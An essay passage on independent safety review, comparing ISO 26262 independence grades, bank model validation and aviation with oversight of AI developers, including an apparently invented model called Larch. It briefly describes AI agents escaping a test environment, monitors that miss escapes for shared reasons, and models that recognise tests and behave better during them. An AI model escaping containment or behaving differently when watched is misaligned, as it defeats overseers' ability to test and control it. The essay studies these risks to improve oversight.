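In April 2026 US bank regulators replaced the 2011 text with more flexible guidance. They left generative AI and AI agents outside its scope because both are new and changing quickly, so a bank that uses a chatbot to assess customers cannot simply follow the guidance. Evidence that effective challenge prevents losses is hard to find because regulators keep most of their findings about individual banks confidential, and banks seldom publish the models that reviewers stopped.

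### Grades of independence in car safety

ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of cars' electrical and electronic systems, is the most precise of the four about what "independent" means. It first came out in 2011 as an adaptation of an older standard for industrial control systems, and no single accident prompted it. Part 2 of the 2018 edition grades the independence of whoever checks a piece of safety work:

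- I0: the company should carry out the check and, if it does, someone other than the author must do it.
- I1: the company must carry out the check, and someone other than the author must do it.
- I2: the checker must come from a different team and not report to the same direct superior.
- I3: the checker must come from a different department or organisation, and be independent of the author's department in management, resources and release authority.

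The required grade rises with the danger. Engineers rate each hazard from A to D by how badly it could hurt people, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could keep control. Steering that could lock at high speed might be rated D. For the overall safety assessment, the standard recommends I0 at level B, and requires I2 at level C and I3 at level D.

Even the lower grades could catch a failure like the one at General Motors. In 2002 a GM engineer approved an ignition switch that he knew did not meet the company's specification. The switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. He later approved a stronger version under the same part number, so colleagues investigating the crashes could not easily see that the part had changed. GM recalled about 2.6 million cars in 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for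 124 deaths. A second person with the specification and the test results could have found the problem in an afternoon, although a colleague on the same team might not have insisted on a new switch.

It is uncertain whether ISO 26262 has reduced deaths, because assessors' reports usually stay with the manufacturer and cars gained better brakes, sensors and crash protection in the same years. The standard's independence grades are still useful as a vocabulary, because a company that uses them to call a reviewer "independent" must specify what the reviewer is independent of.

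The table applies the grades to three invented ways of testing Larch's misuse filter, assuming that the company requires the test in each case.

| Arrangement | How far apart the builder and tester are | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguards engineer tests a filter that a teammate built. Both report to the same team lead | Different people, same direct superior | I1 |
| An evaluation team with its own manager tests the filter. Its manager and the safeguards lead report to one vice-president, who allocates chips to both teams and recommends launch dates | Different direct superiors, but shared management and resources higher up | I2 |
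| A testing department has its own chips and budget. Its head reports to the board's safety committee, and the safeguards department cannot release the model without a separate decision | Separate management, resources and release authority | I3 |

The second arrangement resembles OpenAI's structure since the company merged safety and research in July 2026. If a developer treated help with biological weapons as seriously as car makers treat a steering failure, I2 would not be enough.

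An outside assessor who depends on the developer for chips and records does not reach I3 either. The grades also leave out some of what went wrong at Boeing and JPMorgan. Under I3, the head of testing could own $2 million of the developer's shares, and her staff could lack the skill to notice that the test used only single-message requests. The bankers' three conditions cover both problems, but they are much harder to check than a reporting line.

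### Robinson's call for outside expertise

David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports on 12 launches, argued that AI companies should rely more on safety expertise from other fields. In his Atlantic essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, he wrote that as far as he knew he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aircraft fly safely, running nuclear reactors without a meltdown or helping the financial system grow without collapsing, according to extracts in thezvi's newsletter. He also argued that before anyone builds much more capable systems, researchers need new science to make models act safely when nobody is watching.

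In a radio interview on 10 October, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson explained the first change using the example of a tired aircraft mechanic who ticks the wrong box. At a commercial airport, other safeguards catch the mistake before it causes a disaster. He thought OpenAI's habit of releasing models and learning from their use had worked well for chatbots, but that agents that can act in the world need far more redundancy. The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants* quotes him attributing the summer's mistakes to "the speed and flexibility with which people operate".

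Redundancy works only if the layers fail for different reasons. If two monitors each miss one escape in ten, and their misses are independent, both will miss about one in 100. But they may miss the same one in ten if they are copies of the same model or read the same incomplete log. The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but its MCAS flight-control software read only one at a time. Specialists from aviation or nuclear power would bring long experience of looking for such weaknesses.

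According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving live monitoring, and that it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down. The reply does not address whom the company hires. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's former Mission Alignment team, called Robinson's criticism substantial and correct, and said that safety practices that had worked for 2025's models could no longer prevent serious incidents.

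Miles Brundage agreed too and regretted having helped to popularise the phrase "iterative deployment", OpenAI's name for learning from successive releases. He still thought companies should learn from use what they can't learn any other way, but he objected to shipping products with known flaws just to release them sooner. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that the approach had been a massive success. He argued that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, people will have learned this through iterative deployment. The two positions are fairly close, because a company can release models in steps and still refuse to ship one with a known fault.

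A harder objection is that these practices do not solve alignment. thezvi welcomed Robinson's proposals but thought the industry had needed them six months earlier, and that they would fall well short for AI systems more intelligent than people. Robinson partly agrees. He told the journalist Ezra Klein that alignment is "a science problem" and not an engineering problem, because nobody yet knows how to do it and more effort or money would not be enough. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* found his comparison with nuclear power and aviation very reasonable, but doubted that anyone had defined alignment well enough for the word to make sense.

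The objection is right that inspections can prove less about Larch than about an aircraft. An aircraft inspector can check a wing for cracks because engineers know how metal fails. A reviewer who follows every procedure for Larch can confirm that the tests took place and the monitors were on, but not that Larch has the right aims, because there is no accepted method for checking them. But OpenAI's known failures before the Hugging Face attack were more ordinary, and a nuclear plant's operators would recognise them without knowing anything about neural networks. Staff saw that agents had escaped and let a test continue, and the security chief apparently did not hear about it.

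### Where the comparison fails

Boeing's employees certified designs against written federal regulations, and an ISO 26262 assessor can look up which documents a braking system needs. AI developers hold security certificates based on written standards, but few agreed standards exist for judging whether a model is safe. Gomez and colleagues describe the standards and evaluation methods as still at an early stage, and found little evidence that outsiders check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. An auditor can check whether a developer keeps its commitments, but the developer writes those commitments itself and can change them.

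Reviewers in banking also get regular feedback, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat did from repeat measurements. If a bank's model estimates a loss that trading should exceed on only 1% of days, the bank expects two or three such days in a year of 250 trading days. Under international bank rules, ten or more in a year create a presumption that the model is wrong. Nobody can count failed bioweapon safeguards in this way, and waiting for ten failures would be too dangerous.

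ISO 26262 deals mainly with malfunctions, such as a sensor that gives a false reading. A model that escapes from its test environment may have no broken part, because training made it good at getting past obstacles. Car makers had to write another standard, ISO 21448, for automated driving systems that cause harm while working as built. Models may also recognise a test and behave better during it, as Robinson's essay warns. The closest precedent from the car industry is Volkswagen, whose diesel engines contained software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads, which is an argument for monitoring AI models in use as well as testing them. However, Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software, so investigators could find it in the code, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests without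 anyone intending it or writing code for it.

AI systems also change too fast for the usual procedures. Seven years passed between the first and second editions of the car standard ISO 26262. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train leading models grows four to five times a year. At that rate, it would increase more than 16,000-fold over seven years. Rules about who may stop a test can remain useful through that growth, but a list of approved tests would probably become outdated.

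The last difficulty is that most people who understand a new model well enough to judge it helped to build it or work beside those who did. Other industries have had a milder form of this problem. In the 1990s NASA handed much of the shuttle's operation to a contractor, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the agency lost engineering skill and came to rely on the contractor to find and fix problems. The FAA delegated work to Boeing partly because Boeing had the specialists. But NASA and the FAA could also call on universities, retired engineers and rival manufacturers who had worked on similar machines for decades. A reactor-safety engineer who joins an AI developer knows how a control room should handle alarms, but for the first year or so she will need the developer's own engineers to explain what an alarm about the model means.
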